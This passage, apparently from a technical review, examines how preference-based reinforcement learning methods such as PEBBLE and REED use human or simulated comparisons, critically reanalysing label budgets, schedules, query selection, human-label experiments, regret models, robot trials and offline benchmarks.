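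More comparisons did not always raise the score. Ibarz and colleagues tested budgets of 1,133, 1,700, 3,400 and 6,800 comparisons, and the scores in Beamrider and Q\*bert fell when the budget doubled from 3,400 to 6,800. Each score is an average of only three runs, so chance may explain both drops. In six of the nine games, agents trained with both comparisons and human demonstrations scored higher at every budget than agents that only imitated the demonstrations.

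The agent's observations can matter more than the number of comparisons. In tests by Metcalf and colleagues, PEBBLE with 1,000 comparisons scored 0.85 on Walker from joint positions and similar readings but only 0.11 from images. On Cheetah, the scores were 0.87 and 0.03. The number of comparisons that is enough with joint readings may therefore be far too small for a robot with only a camera.

The robot-arm tasks need more comparisons even with joint readings, possibly because the arm's situation changes little from one moment to the next. For Meta-World, Metcalf and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.9 between observations in the replay buffer. A similarity of 1 means that two observations point in the same direction. When segments look so alike, the network learns less from each comparison.

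### Rounds and human time

Lee and colleagues collected comparisons in rounds of equal size. The table converts their PEBBLE budgets into rounds and into working time for a person, at the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues measured:

| Task | Budget | Comparisons per round | Rounds | Steps between rounds | Answering time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 500 | 50 | 10 | 20,000 | 25 to 42 minutes |
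| Walker | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 20,000 | 50 to 83 minutes |
| Quadruped | 2,000 | 200 | 10 | 30,000 | 1.7 to 2.8 hours |
| Meta-World | 10,000 | 50 | 200 | 5,000 | 8 to 14 hours |
| Meta-World | 20,000 | 100 | 200 | 5,000 | 17 to 28 hours |

At the same speed, the 700 comparisons that nearly matched the true reward on MuJoCo would take 35 to 58 minutes. Ibarz and colleagues assumed 750 labels an hour, or 4.8 seconds each. At that rate, their smallest budget would take an hour and a half and their largest about nine hours.

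The larger budgets in the table have more comparisons per round, but the number of rounds for each type of task stays the same. These experiments can therefore show the effect of adding comparisons but not of adding rounds.

The last round can also come long before training ends. Metcalf and colleagues used ten rounds at the same intervals, so they finished asking for comparisons within the first 200,000 of 500,000 steps on Walker and the first 300,000 of a million on Quadruped. The policy then trained on a fixed reward for the remaining steps.

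If training is too short, the program may not use its full budget of comparisons. For Button Press, Metcalf and colleagues list 500,000 training steps with a round of 100 comparisons every 5,000 steps, which allows only about 100 rounds, or 10,000 comparisons. If those settings are accurate, the Button Press result reported for 20,000 comparisons used only about half that many.

The number of rounds matters to the person labeling, as well as the total time. Ten rounds of 200 comparisons require ten sittings of 10 to 17 minutes, whereas 200 rounds of 100 require 200 sittings of 5 to 8 minutes, with the simulation paused each time until the answers arrive. Ibarz and colleagues avoided this by letting people label clips about every six hours, each time covering about 12 of the 500 training cycles. A full run would then take about 42 sittings over ten days.

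The time per comparison depends on the length of the clips, so the same number of comparisons can require different amounts of work. Christiano and colleagues found that people need a while to understand even a very short clip, and that beyond a certain length, judging time grows roughly in proportion to clip length. Longer clips were more useful per comparison but less useful per frame, so they chose the shortest length at which this proportional growth had begun. When they used single frames instead of clips on the MuJoCo tasks, performance was much worse, and they estimated that matching the results from clips would have required significantly more comparisons.

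In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one Atari run cost about $25. They concluded that cutting the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns. But these costs are for a single run. Lee and colleagues tuned their algorithms separately for each task, which takes additional runs, and with human labels, a person would have to answer new questions for each one.

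### Why the comparisons must be spread over training

Christiano and colleagues tested collecting all the comparisons before training the policy, with 700 simulated comparisons for the MuJoCo tasks and 5,000 for the Atari games. The agents performed poorly. The reward network had learned only part of the true reward, and maximising that part sometimes led to bizarre behaviour.

In Pong, some of these agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. They repeated the same sequence of moves in extremely long rallies. The early comparisons probably explain this. An untrained player misses most balls, so its clips contain many lost points and very few won ones. The network can learn from such clips that missing is bad, but it learns little about winning. It then predicts a nearly maximal reward for an endless rally, because the agent never misses. If the teacher could compare a rally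 with a clip in which the agent scores, the next refit could correct the mistake.

Some early comparisons are still necessary, since the policy has nothing useful to train on until the reward network has learned something. Christiano and colleagues therefore collected a large first batch of comparisons, then gradually lowered the rate. In the Atari games, they also fitted the network to only the most recent 3,000 labels so that new behaviour received enough weight. With a budget of 5,500 labels, the oldest eventually no longer directly influenced the reward.

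Ibarz and colleagues used a similar schedule. In their largest budget, 500 labels came from the initial policy. The other 6,300 arrived at a rate roughly proportional to

$$\frac{5}{T+5}$$

where *T* is the number of training steps so far, in millions. Over a run of 50 million steps, this works out at about 53 comparisons in the first cycle of 100,000 steps and about 5 in the last. Just over half of the 6,300 labels arrive in the first quarter of training.

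Lee and colleagues tested whether such a schedule is better than equal rounds. They trained PEBBLE with the Oracle teacher, ten times for each setting, and kept the total number of comparisons the same. The decaying schedule doubled the size of the first round, and the increasing schedule halved it. For 2,000 comparisons in ten rounds, the schedules would look roughly like this:

| Schedule | First round | Last round |
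|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 200 | 200 |
| Decaying | 400 | 110 |
| Increasing | 100 | 300 |

(The last rounds are calculated from the paper's formulas. These formulas use a time constant that the paper describes as the length of an episode. But with episodes of 1,000 steps, the decaying schedule would put most of the comparisons in the first round, which contradicts the reported doubling. The calculation therefore assumes a longer constant that fits the doubling or halving.)

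Neither alternative brought a large gain on most tasks, and Lee and colleagues describe both as less effective than equal rounds. This is consistent with the Pong result, because even the decaying schedule leaves about 80% of the comparisons for later rounds, so the teacher still sees the improving policy's behaviour. The choice between these schedules seems to matter much less than continuing to collect comparisons during training. A schedule that responds to the agent's progress might do better, but Lee and colleagues did not test one.

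### Choosing which pairs to compare

The program can also try to get more out of each answer by choosing its questions. It usually draws a large set of random pairs and then keeps the most informative ones. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many pairs as they needed. There are three main ways to choose:

- **Ensemble disagreement:** Several reward networks, usually three, learn from the same comparisons. The program picks the pairs on which their predictions differ most.
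- **Entropy:** The program picks the pairs about which a single network is least certain, which are those with a predicted probability close to 0.5.
- **Coverage:** The program ignores the predictions and picks pairs that represent the whole set well. It chooses them so that no remaining pair is far from its nearest chosen pair, as measured by the distance between their states.

Selecting pairs by disagreement can give different results from selecting them by entropy. Suppose three networks give the probability that the teacher prefers the first segment as 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for pair A, and as 0.5 each for pair B. The variance of their predictions is 0.107 for pair A and zero for pair B, so selecting by disagreement favours pair A. At least two of the networks must be wrong about that pair, and an answer would help to correct them. The entropy of a single network's prediction is at its maximum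 for pair B, although the three networks may agree on 0.5 because the segments are equally good.

Experiments with these methods have had mixed results:

| Study | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues (2017) | MuJoCo and Atari | Choosing by disagreement made performance worse than random choice on some tasks |
| Ibarz and colleagues (2018) | Atari | Disagreement was no better than random choice and slowed down the training of the reward |
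| Lee and colleagues (2021) | Quadruped | Disagreement and entropy were better than random choice, but coverage was not |

Lee and colleagues ran each method ten times with 1,000 and with 2,000 comparisons. They also counted how often the Equal teacher declared a tie. Choosing comparisons by disagreement or entropy led to more ties than choosing them at random, yet the policies still had higher returns. A tie can therefore be useful when the network had not already predicted that the two segments were equally good.

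The tasks may explain some of the conflict. Quadruped is a single task, on which PEBBLE chooses from a replay buffer that contains both early exploration and later behaviour. The network may often be able to predict random pairs from such a mixture already. Ibarz and colleagues drew only on clips from the latest training cycle, which are probably more alike. The method is also imprecise, since three networks give only a rough estimate of uncertainty. Christiano and colleagues call the method a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate how much each answer is likely to improve the result.

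Pairs that the network is uncertain about may also be harder for the teacher to judge, since people and the Stoc teacher err most often on close pairs. An advantage measured with Oracle may shrink when the teacher makes such errors. A good question is one that the teacher can answer reliably and whose answer the network can't yet predict. SPEAR, the VLM method by Wu, Liu and colleagues, avoids pairs that are hard to tell apart.

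Choosing comparisons by disagreement has become a common default, although the experiments do not support it on every task. Metcalf and colleagues used it throughout because they considered it the most reliable of the methods Lee and colleagues compared. Random choice is still a necessary baseline for any new task.

### Learning from behaviour without labels

Fifty comparisons on Walker cover at most 5,000 of the 500,000 steps the agent takes over the whole run, since each comparison shows two segments of 50 steps. Several methods try to learn from the remaining behaviour without asking the teacher about it.

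REED does this by training the reward network to predict the effects of actions. Before each feedback round, the network trains on everything in the replay buffer. It converts a state and an action into a list of numbers and uses them to predict a similar list for the next state. The final layer then learns from the comparisons how to turn these numbers into a reward. Two actions with similar consequences should get similar numbers, so the network can learn about both from one comparison.

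Metcalf and colleagues tested two forms of this exercise. In the distillation form, the network makes its prediction as similar as possible to the actual next state. In the contrastive form, it must also distinguish the actual next state from other states. The distillation form often failed on robot-arm tasks, because the network could get an almost perfect score by giving every state the same numbers. The contrastive form avoids this shortcut. The table compares its scores with PEBBLE's, averaged over ten runs with the Oracle teacher:

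| Comparisons | Walker, PEBBLE | Walker, REED | Cheetah, PEBBLE | Cheetah, REED | Quadruped, PEBBLE | Quadruped, REED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 200 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| 500 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 1.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 1.10 |

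Two of these scores are doubtful. The paper's summary table gives REED 0.31 instead of 0.83 on Quadruped with 50 comparisons, and assigns the 0.83 to a competing method. On Walker with 1,000 comparisons, the paper lists identical results for both forms of REED with all six teachers, which suggests a copying error.

Metcalf and colleagues claim that REED with 50 comparisons performs as well as existing methods with 500. Apart from the conflicting figure, the Quadruped results support this, with REED scoring 0.83 and PEBBLE 0.56. But REED scores lower than PEBBLE on Walker (0.62 against 0.74) and Cheetah (0.70 against 0.86). The standard error of each difference is about 0.1, so the Walker results are compatible with equal performance but do not establish it. REED's gain over PEBBLE is much clearer when both use 50 comparisons.

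On robot-arm tasks, it is less certain that learning about the environment is what helps. REED also changes the reward network's architecture so that it processes the state and the action separately before combining them. When Metcalf and colleagues tested this change alone, it did slightly worse than PEBBLE on Walker, so REED's gain there must come from the prediction exercise. But on Button Press, the changed network without the exercise beat REED at every budget. With 2,500 comparisons, PEBBLE scored 0.37, REED 0.49 and the changed network alone 0.58. These differences are uncertain too, but they give no evidence that the exercise helps on this task.

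The same study tested three earlier ways of saving comparisons:

- SURF adds artificial labels where the reward network is already confident, and creates altered copies of labelled segments.
- RUNE makes the agent explore situations about which the reward networks disagree.
- MRN takes the policy's performance into account when it updates the reward.

On Walker with 50 comparisons, SURF scored 0.47, MRN 0.38 and RUNE 0.23, compared with 0.21 for PEBBLE. The methods change different parts of the learning loop, so an experimenter could combine them.

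### Starting from poor behaviour or demonstrations

SDP saves comparisons by teaching the network about bad behaviour in advance. Muslimani and Taylor use the following steps:

1. A random policy collects data, typically 50,000 steps.
2. The program gives every one of these steps the lowest reward possible in the task and trains the reward network to predict it.
3. The program also puts the data in the agent's replay buffer. The agent trains for a short time, so that its behaviour begins to change.
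4. The teacher starts comparing segments of this new behaviour.

The teacher then doesn't need to use the first comparisons on random twitching. The labels in step 2 are often slightly wrong, since even a random policy sometimes does something useful, but the error is small if nearly all of the behaviour is poor. It would be larger in a task where random behaviour already earns a substantial part of the reward. The experimenter must also know the lowest possible reward.

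Muslimani and Taylor compared PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE and MRN with and without SDP on nine locomotion and robot-arm tasks, making 36 comparisons. SDP significantly improved the final return or the speed of learning in 23 of them, and made no result significantly worse. Each comparison had two chances to show an improvement at the 5% level, but chance alone would produce only about two false positives. The absence of significant harm is weaker evidence, because a moderate loss could easily go undetected with five runs per setting.

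The experiments gave both versions the same number of comparisons on each task, and SDP often got a better result. The count of 23 does not show how many fewer comparisons SDP would need to match the other version.

Demonstrations of good behaviour can reduce the number of comparisons needed. Ibarz and colleagues found that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In Q\*bert, agents with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons did better than agents with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. The program also paired each clip from the first batch with a clip of human play and automatically marked the human clip as better, which increased the initial comparisons from 500 to 1,500. These automatic labels helped in games that are difficult to explore, such as Montezuma's Revenge, but hurt in Breakout, where the human player had missed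 the best strategy.

### Reading a curve of score against budget

When two methods' scores are plotted against the number of comparisons, the vertical distance between the curves shows how much better one method scores with the same number of comparisons, and the horizontal distance shows how many more comparisons the other needs to reach the same score. Claims such as "half the feedback" are about the horizontal distance, which can vary greatly depending on the score chosen.

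The scores for PEBBLE and REED illustrate this. The table estimates the number of comparisons at which each method first reaches a target, by interpolating between the tested budgets on a logarithmic scale:

| Task | Target score | PEBBLE | REED | PEBBLE's budget divided by REED's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 0.70 | 200 | 50 | 4 |
| Cheetah | 0.73 | 225 | 200 | 1.1 |
| Cheetah | 0.85 | 470 | 340 | 1.4 |
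| Walker | 0.80 | 730 | 125 | 6 |
| Walker | 0.90 | More than 1,000 | 500 | More than 2 |

On Cheetah, REED needs a quarter as many comparisons as PEBBLE to score 0.70, but almost as many to score 0.73. The saving changes this much because REED's results are uneven. It scores 0.70 with 50 comparisons, 0.64 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. More comparisons are unlikely to have made the reward worse, so the drop at 100 is probably due to chance. The apparent fourfold saving could come from a single lucky average at 50 comparisons.

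Chance has an even greater effect where the curve is nearly flat. PEBBLE scores 0.86 on Cheetah with 500 comparisons and 0.87 with 1,000, so raising the target from 0.86 to 0.87 doubles the number of comparisons required, even though each score has a standard error of about 0.05. A claimed saving is more convincing if it holds for several targets on the steep part of the curve and if the experimenter chose those targets before seeing the results.

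The baseline also has to be the same for both methods. On Walker with 50 comparisons, Metcalf and colleagues report normalised returns of 0.51 for PrefPPO and 0.21 for PEBBLE, but the PrefPPO figure probably uses PPO as its baseline, while the PEBBLE figure uses SAC. PPO generally learns more slowly, so it is easier to match, and PrefPPO's higher score may not mean that it needs fewer comparisons. Testing that would require plotting the true returns of both methods or dividing them by the same number.

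## Experiments with human labels

When people replace the simulated teacher, the trained policies usually score about the same or somewhat worse, but human labels have produced better policies on some tasks.

### Contractors on MuJoCo and Atari

Christiano and colleagues hired contractors who knew neither the tasks nor the algorithm. The contractors received a one- or two-sentence description of each task and had to choose the clip in which better things happened, judging only what they could see. For Hopper, they judged clips mainly on movement to the right and used height to decide close cases. The contractors played each Atari game for five minutes before labelling it. An author labelled two of the eight MuJoCo tasks, Reacher and Half-Cheetah, because time was short.

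On most MuJoCo tasks, 700 human comparisons were only slightly less effective than 700 simulated ones. Depending on the task, human labels were 50% to 100% as efficient as simulated ones. Human labels did clearly better on Ant, but this may be because of the labeling instructions, which put standing upright ahead of speed. The built-in reward has only a simple bonus for staying upright, and a simulated teacher with the same priorities as the instructions might have done just as well.

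On most Atari games, agents trained on 5,500 human comparisons did as well as or slightly worse than agents trained on 5,500 simulated ones, and often about as well as agents trained on 3,300 simulated ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the shortfall may come from labelling mistakes, disagreement between contractors working on the same run, and irregular working hours, which concentrated the labels in a few stretches of training. In Q\*bert, the agent never learned to clear the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, the contractors favoured any progress towards overtaking another car, and the agent outperformed one trained on the true reward with the same algorithm.

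Each human result comes from a single run, while the simulated results are averages of five runs on MuJoCo and three on Atari. If human and simulated labels were equally good, the human run would have a 1 in 6 chance of beating all five simulated runs on any one MuJoCo task, so this should happen by luck on one or two of the eight tasks. On any one Atari game, the human run would have a 1 in 4 chance of doing worse than all three simulated runs, which should happen by luck in about two of the seven games.

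One win on Ant and one failure on Q\*bert are therefore weak evidence about those tasks, although the gap on Ant was large and has a plausible cause. A single run also can't separate the effect of human labels from the effect of the particular people who gave them. On Hopper, for example, progress was irregular because one contractor departed from the labelling schedule. The runs do show that non-experts can train these policies, since one success is enough to show that. The pattern over 15 tasks is more informative than any single result, because most of the human runs would have failed if human labels were generally much worse.

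### Attempts to shape the reward

Ibarz and colleagues gave contractors similar instructions and tested budgets of 3,400 and 6,800 human comparisons, both with human demonstrations. Human labels did better than simulated ones only in Beamrider. They did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and about the same in most other games. They did not do clearly worse in Q\*bert, so the earlier failure there doesn't mean that human labels can't work for that game. The demonstrations and the different optimiser may have helped.

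Analysis of the labels showed that people preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This preference created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour, although it could have helped in games where rewards are rare.

For example, suppose that a person prefers clips in which the character approaches a ladder. The reward network sees only the last few frames, so it may learn to give a reward of 0.1 for every step near the ladder. An agent that paces there for 1,000 steps would receive a total of 100, and it would stop receiving this reward if it climbed. Shaping is safe if moving away subtracts exactly as much reward as approaching added, because a round trip then adds up to zero, but the person's answers don't guarantee this. The passive agent in Montezuma's Revenge and the dropped balls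 in Pong and Breakout had a similar cause, since people were judging the style of play as well as the points.

Human labels can also miss details without doing much harm. In Q\*bert, the reward learned from them did not reflect whether the agent had coloured one tile or two in a short clip, but it followed the game score well over 1,000 steps. The pattern was similar in Hero. The plots behind these findings favour simulated labels because they compare the best of several simulated runs with the only human run.

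### Crowd labels in Uni-RLHF

*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) collected labels from about 100 paid workers, none of whom had a background in reinforcement learning or robotics. Each worker received a task description, judging criteria and five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. The researchers mixed in some pairs with known expert answers, discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold, and revised the task descriptions when they saw common mistakes.

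They tested this procedure on a driving task, a left turn across traffic, for which experts had labelled 300 segments. The examples and the filter each improved accuracy, and the final labels matched the experts' 98% of the time. This figure covers only one task and excludes labels that the filter removed. Unfiltered crowd labels would probably be less accurate.

The policies learned offline, from fixed datasets of recorded behaviour. The table compares crowd labels with simulated labels for three training algorithms and two kinds of reward network. The plain network scores each step separately, while the transformer takes earlier steps into account and gives the steps of a segment different weights. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. Each score averages several datasets, with three runs on each.

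| Algorithm | Tasks | True reward | Plain, simulated | Plain, crowd | Transformer, simulated | Transformer, crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Locomotion | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| IQL | Mazes | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 | 57.7 | 56.1 |
| IQL | Robot hand | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 | 55.4 | 54.1 |
| CQL | Locomotion | 78.3 | 50.9 | 50.1 | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| CQL | Mazes | 50.7 | 29.3 | 37.1 | 45.6 | 50.1 |
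| CQL | Robot hand | 2.1 | 42.4 | 40.2 | 41.6 | 42.2 |
| TD3BC | Locomotion | 76.5 | 74.8 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 71.8 |
| TD3BC | Mazes | 19.3 | 28.4 | 23.8 | 21.6 | 25.4 |
| TD3BC | Robot hand | 14.2 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 5.6 |

Crowd labels give higher scores than simulated labels in only one of the nine rows with the plain network, but in six with the transformer. One possible reason is that the plain network adds up separate step rewards, as the simulated teacher does, while people may base their choice on a few key moments. Yuan and colleagues likewise suggest that the transformer captures key events in a way closer to human judgment. But many of the gaps are small, and with IQL, the most consistent of the three algorithms, simulated labels give higher scores in every row, by 0.4 to 4.1 points.

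The true-reward column is not a reliable upper limit. CQL collapsed on the robot-hand tasks when trained on the true reward, so dividing by its score of 2.1 would give a normalised return of about 20. The TD3BC scores for the three Walker datasets also match the IQL scores to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

In five Atari games with 2,000 comparisons each, crowd labels led to a higher average score than simulated labels in every game. The gap was clear only in Breakout, where the scores were 33.5 with crowd labels, 3.0 with simulated labels and 79.9 with the true reward. Ibarz and colleagues found the opposite in Breakout, but the training methods differ so much that the conflict may have little to do with the labels. An agent that learns online can learn to reach situations where the learned reward is wrong, while offline training keeps the policy closer to the recorded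 behaviour.

Yuan and colleagues also tested three driving tasks. The hand-written reward combined eight factors, so it was itself an attempt to describe good driving. Success rates averaged 71% with crowd labels, 63% with simulated labels and 70% with the hand-written reward. Most of the crowd labels' advantage over simulated labels came from the left turn, where the rates were 70% and 52%.

### Regret instead of summed reward

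In a maze task, for example, a robot might lose 1 point per step until it reaches the goal. If one clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away, both clips have a summed reward of −2. An error-free simulated teacher would call them a tie, but most people would prefer the first.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge a segment by its regret, which measures how far its decisions fall short of the best possible ones. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment is

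$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left(R + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right)$$

Here $R$ is the segment's summed reward and $V^*(s)$ is the highest return any policy can get from state $s$. If both clips begin five steps from the goal, then $V^*(s_{\text{start}})$ is −5. The first clip ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With negative regret in place of summed reward, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 98% probability that the person prefers the first clip.

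When results depend partly on chance, the model scores each action by comparing it with the best one available, not by its actual outcome. Under this model, buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even if the ticket wins, whereas summed reward would favour it.

Knox and colleagues tested the idea with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person learned the rules of a delivery game, played several rounds and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. In the game, a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. The player earns 50 points for reaching the destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and usually loses 1 or 2 for each move. The researchers removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred to hit a sheep. This left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

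On answers not used for fitting, the average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that the regret model typically assigned a probability of 57% to the answer the person gave, and the summed-reward model 54%. Regret is therefore the better model, but it leaves much of people's behaviour unexplained. More direct evidence comes from pairs with the same difference in summed reward, where people tended to prefer the segment that ended in a more promising position relative to its start.

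To measure the effect on policies, they divided the answers into equal parts, learned a reward from each part under both the regret model and the summed-reward model, and computed the best policy for each reward. With about 180 or more answers per part, both models always led to near-optimal policies, though those from the regret model nearly always scored slightly higher. With 18 to 91 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often, but the difference was not statistically significant at 18. They had added pairs to the data specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without these pairs, its policies did worse than random policies.

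Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited labels based on regret always determine a reward with the right optimal policies, while labels based on summed reward may not. One reason, as with early episode endings, is that comparisons of summed reward can't determine a constant added to the reward at every step. In the maze, a reward of +1 per step fits these comparisons as well as −1 does, but with +1 the best policy avoids the goal forever. Regret-based labels would differ between the two rewards, because different actions are optimal under each.

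The regret model has only been shown to work with people in a small grid world whose rules they had just learned. It assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is harder with an unfamiliar robot. It also takes more computation, because every change to the learned reward changes the best possible return from each state. Knox and colleagues estimate these returns from a set of policies prepared in advance instead of recomputing them exactly.

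The usual simulated teacher and reward network are both based on the assumption that a segment's value is the sum of its rewards, and the finding is evidence against this. Two methods could therefore rank differently with human labels, particularly if one relies more heavily on this assumption.

The mismatch doesn't necessarily make the policy worse. Regret is also a sum over steps, where each term is how far the action fell short of the best one. A network that adds up step rewards can therefore fit regret-based labels, but the "reward" it learns measures how good each decision was. Such a reward is easy to optimise because it penalises every bad action immediately. This could explain some of the cases in which human labels worked better than simulated ones, but the MuJoCo and Atari experiments did not test it.

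In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten people with at least a year of experience in reinforcement learning gave feedback for 21 minutes with each of two tools. 12.8% of their preferences disagreed with the true reward when they compared pairs, and 10.8% did when they used an interactive display of many behaviours. Some of these preferences may be sensible judgments by another standard rather than labelling errors.

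In *Residual Reward Models*, five volunteers saw the true return of each segment above its animation, as a guide for ambiguous pairs. Most of them still preferred the segment with the lower return in some comparisons, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect. Showing the return probably made their answers more similar to a simulated teacher's, so the two might have differed more without it.

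### Behaviours with no true reward

For goals that have no reward function, Christiano and colleagues described the goal in words, had a person judge how well the agent fulfilled it, and published videos. Besides the backflip, they taught Half-Cheetah to move forward on one leg with 800 comparisons. They used about 1,300 to teach a car in Enduro to stay level with other cars. The car did so for a substantial part of each episode, but changes in the background confused it. People later taught PEBBLE agents similar behaviours, such as a Hopper backflip and a Quadruped waving one front leg, again with videos as evidence.

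A video can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how reliable it is. If a policy succeeds in one attempt out of five, ten recordings have an 89% chance of including at least one success. The judgment in the 2017 study also lacks independence, because the researchers chose the goals, gave the labels and presented the results themselves.

In a stronger test, researchers would fix the number of attempts in advance and show all of them to judges who do not know which method produced each one. The researchers could also define a simple measure after training, such as the number of backflips that end upright or the share of time the car stays level. These measures would not capture everything about the behaviour, but they would let researchers compare two methods.

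### Trials on real robots

Real robots have no built-in reward for scoring a trained policy, so people usually count successful attempts. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, trained a robot arm on four tasks: setting a table, moving toast to a plate, folding shorts and placing a cube in a chosen bowl. They asked people to compare attempts separately on each of several criteria, such as speed, hygiene or the quality of a fold, rather than choose the better attempt overall. For the toast task, people wrote the criteria themselves.

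The method works as follows:

1. People compare videos of two complete attempts on each criterion.
2. A vision-language model learns to score an attempt on any criterion described in words.
3. The policy learns to imitate the recorded attempts, with their scores as part of its instructions.
4. At test time, the researchers ask the policy for high scores on the criteria they want.

The table shows success rates in percent with standard errors. One baseline uses one overall preference per pair, on the same number of pairs. Another uses more of these preferences, to match the total number of answers. The last uses no preferences and imitates the original demonstrations plus the robot's successful attempts.

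| Task | Pairs | Separate criteria | Overall, same pairs | Overall, more answers | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set table | 325 | 94 ± 2 | 64 ± 6 | 77 ± 3 | 65 ± 4 |
| Plate toast | 295 | 70 ± 10 | 0 ± 0 | 10 ± 7 | 30 ± 10 |
| Fold shorts | 239 | 55 ± 11 | 25 ± 10 | 30 ± 10 | 25 ± 10 |
| Place cube | 250 | 81 ± 9 | 43 ± 11 | 19 ± 9 | 29 ± 10 |
| Average | | 75 ± 4 | 33 ± 4 | 34 ± 4 | 37 ± 4 |

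Torne and colleagues emphasise that their average is 38 percentage points above the next best. The cube task accounts for part of this gap. A policy trained on one overall score cannot be told which of the three bowls to use, so about a third of its attempts should succeed by chance. Without this task, the gap to the best baseline is still large, at about 33 points. The advantage is clear for toast but less certain for shorts, where the results, 55% against 30%, differ by about 1.7 standard errors.

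Separate criteria worked better than overall preferences even with about the same number of answers. On the toast task, 1,492 overall preferences led to 10% success, while 295 pairs with about five answers each led to 70%. Torne and colleagues found that overall preferences were ambiguous, for example when the robot picked up the toast with its fingers in one attempt and dropped it from the spatula in the other. Separate criteria were also about 1.85 times faster per answer because several answers share one viewing of the videos. At that rate, labeling a pair with five answers takes about 2.7 times as long as labeling a pair with one.

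Torne and colleagues report 20 attempts per method on each task, so the standard errors describe variation between attempts, not between training runs. The table-setting scores can't be simple success counts, because 94% of 20 is not a whole number. Their small standard errors suggest partial credit for each item placed. The paper does not state how many people gave the labels. In a simulated task with two objects, the method's 84% was too close to the best baseline's 79% to establish a difference.

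Studies can use far fewer questions when the program selects them carefully. In *CRED* (2026), participants answered six questions per task about tabletop and navigation robots. The study measured the correlation between the learned rewards and reference rewards, then ran the learned rewards on real robots and presented the results in a video. The correlation doesn't measure how often the robots succeeded.

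Success counts can miss differences that people care about. In *RoboArena* (2025), which compares existing robot policies without learning rewards, evaluators watched two policies attempt the same task, estimated how much of it each completed and chose the one they preferred. In 11% of the comparisons, the preference did not match the completion scores. In one case, both policies almost finished the task, but the evaluator preferred the one that moved decisively over the one that reached that point by chance after several attempts.

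## Experiments on fixed datasets

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour, without new interaction with the environment. This makes experiments with learned rewards easier to run and repeat, but it also makes a good score harder to interpret, because on many datasets the policy does well even when the reward is meaningless.

### The offline procedure

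Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, describe a method called OPRL, which follows the usual design:

1. The program cuts segments out of the recorded behaviour and chooses pairs of them.
2. A teacher compares each pair, and a reward network learns from the answers with the Bradley–Terry loss.
3. The network gives every step in the dataset a reward, which replaces any recorded one.
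4. An offline algorithm trains a policy on the relabelled dataset.
5. The experimenters run the finished policy in the environment and score it with the true reward.

Only step 5 needs the environment. In online training, every new run needs new labels from the teacher, but with a fixed dataset, experimenters can collect one set of labels and reuse it for every method and seed, as Yuan and colleagues did with their crowd labels. They can't do this if the program chooses pairs based on what the reward network has already learned, as OPRL does, because each run then needs labels for different pairs.

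*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained both the reward and the policy for a robot-arm task in only about an hour on one graphics card.

The drawback is that the agent can't try new actions. The algorithm has to estimate the value of actions missing from the dataset, and if it overestimates one, no new experience will correct the error. Most offline algorithms therefore stay close to the recorded actions or assume that unfamiliar ones turn out badly, which researchers call pessimism. Pessimism limits the harm from bad estimates, but it can also hide the effects of a bad reward function.

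### Trivial rewards on standard datasets

Shin and colleagues tested whether training on the datasets in D4RL, a widely used offline benchmark, requires an informative reward. They replaced every reward with either zero or the dataset's average reward, then trained policies with advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those followed by a higher return than expected.

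The dataset names describe the policy that recorded the data: random, medium or expert. "Medium-expert" mixes two of these, and "medium-replay" contains the varied behaviour of a policy still in training. The scores are average true returns over three runs:

| Dataset | Random policy | Zero reward | Average reward | True reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-Ring-random | −166.2 | −44.3 | −42.9 | −42.5 | 0.3% |
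| **Flow-Merge-random** | 117.0 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 160.3 | 57.7% |
| **Maze2D-Umaze** | 49.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 104.4 | 87.3% |
| **Maze2D-Medium** | 44.8 | 34.5 | 30.5 | 134.6 | 86.3% |
| **HalfCheetah-random** | −285.8 | −48.3 | −49.4 | 11.0 | 20.0% |
| HalfCheetah-medium-replay | −285.8 | 3,830.2 | 3,934.7 | 4,138.2 | 4.6% |
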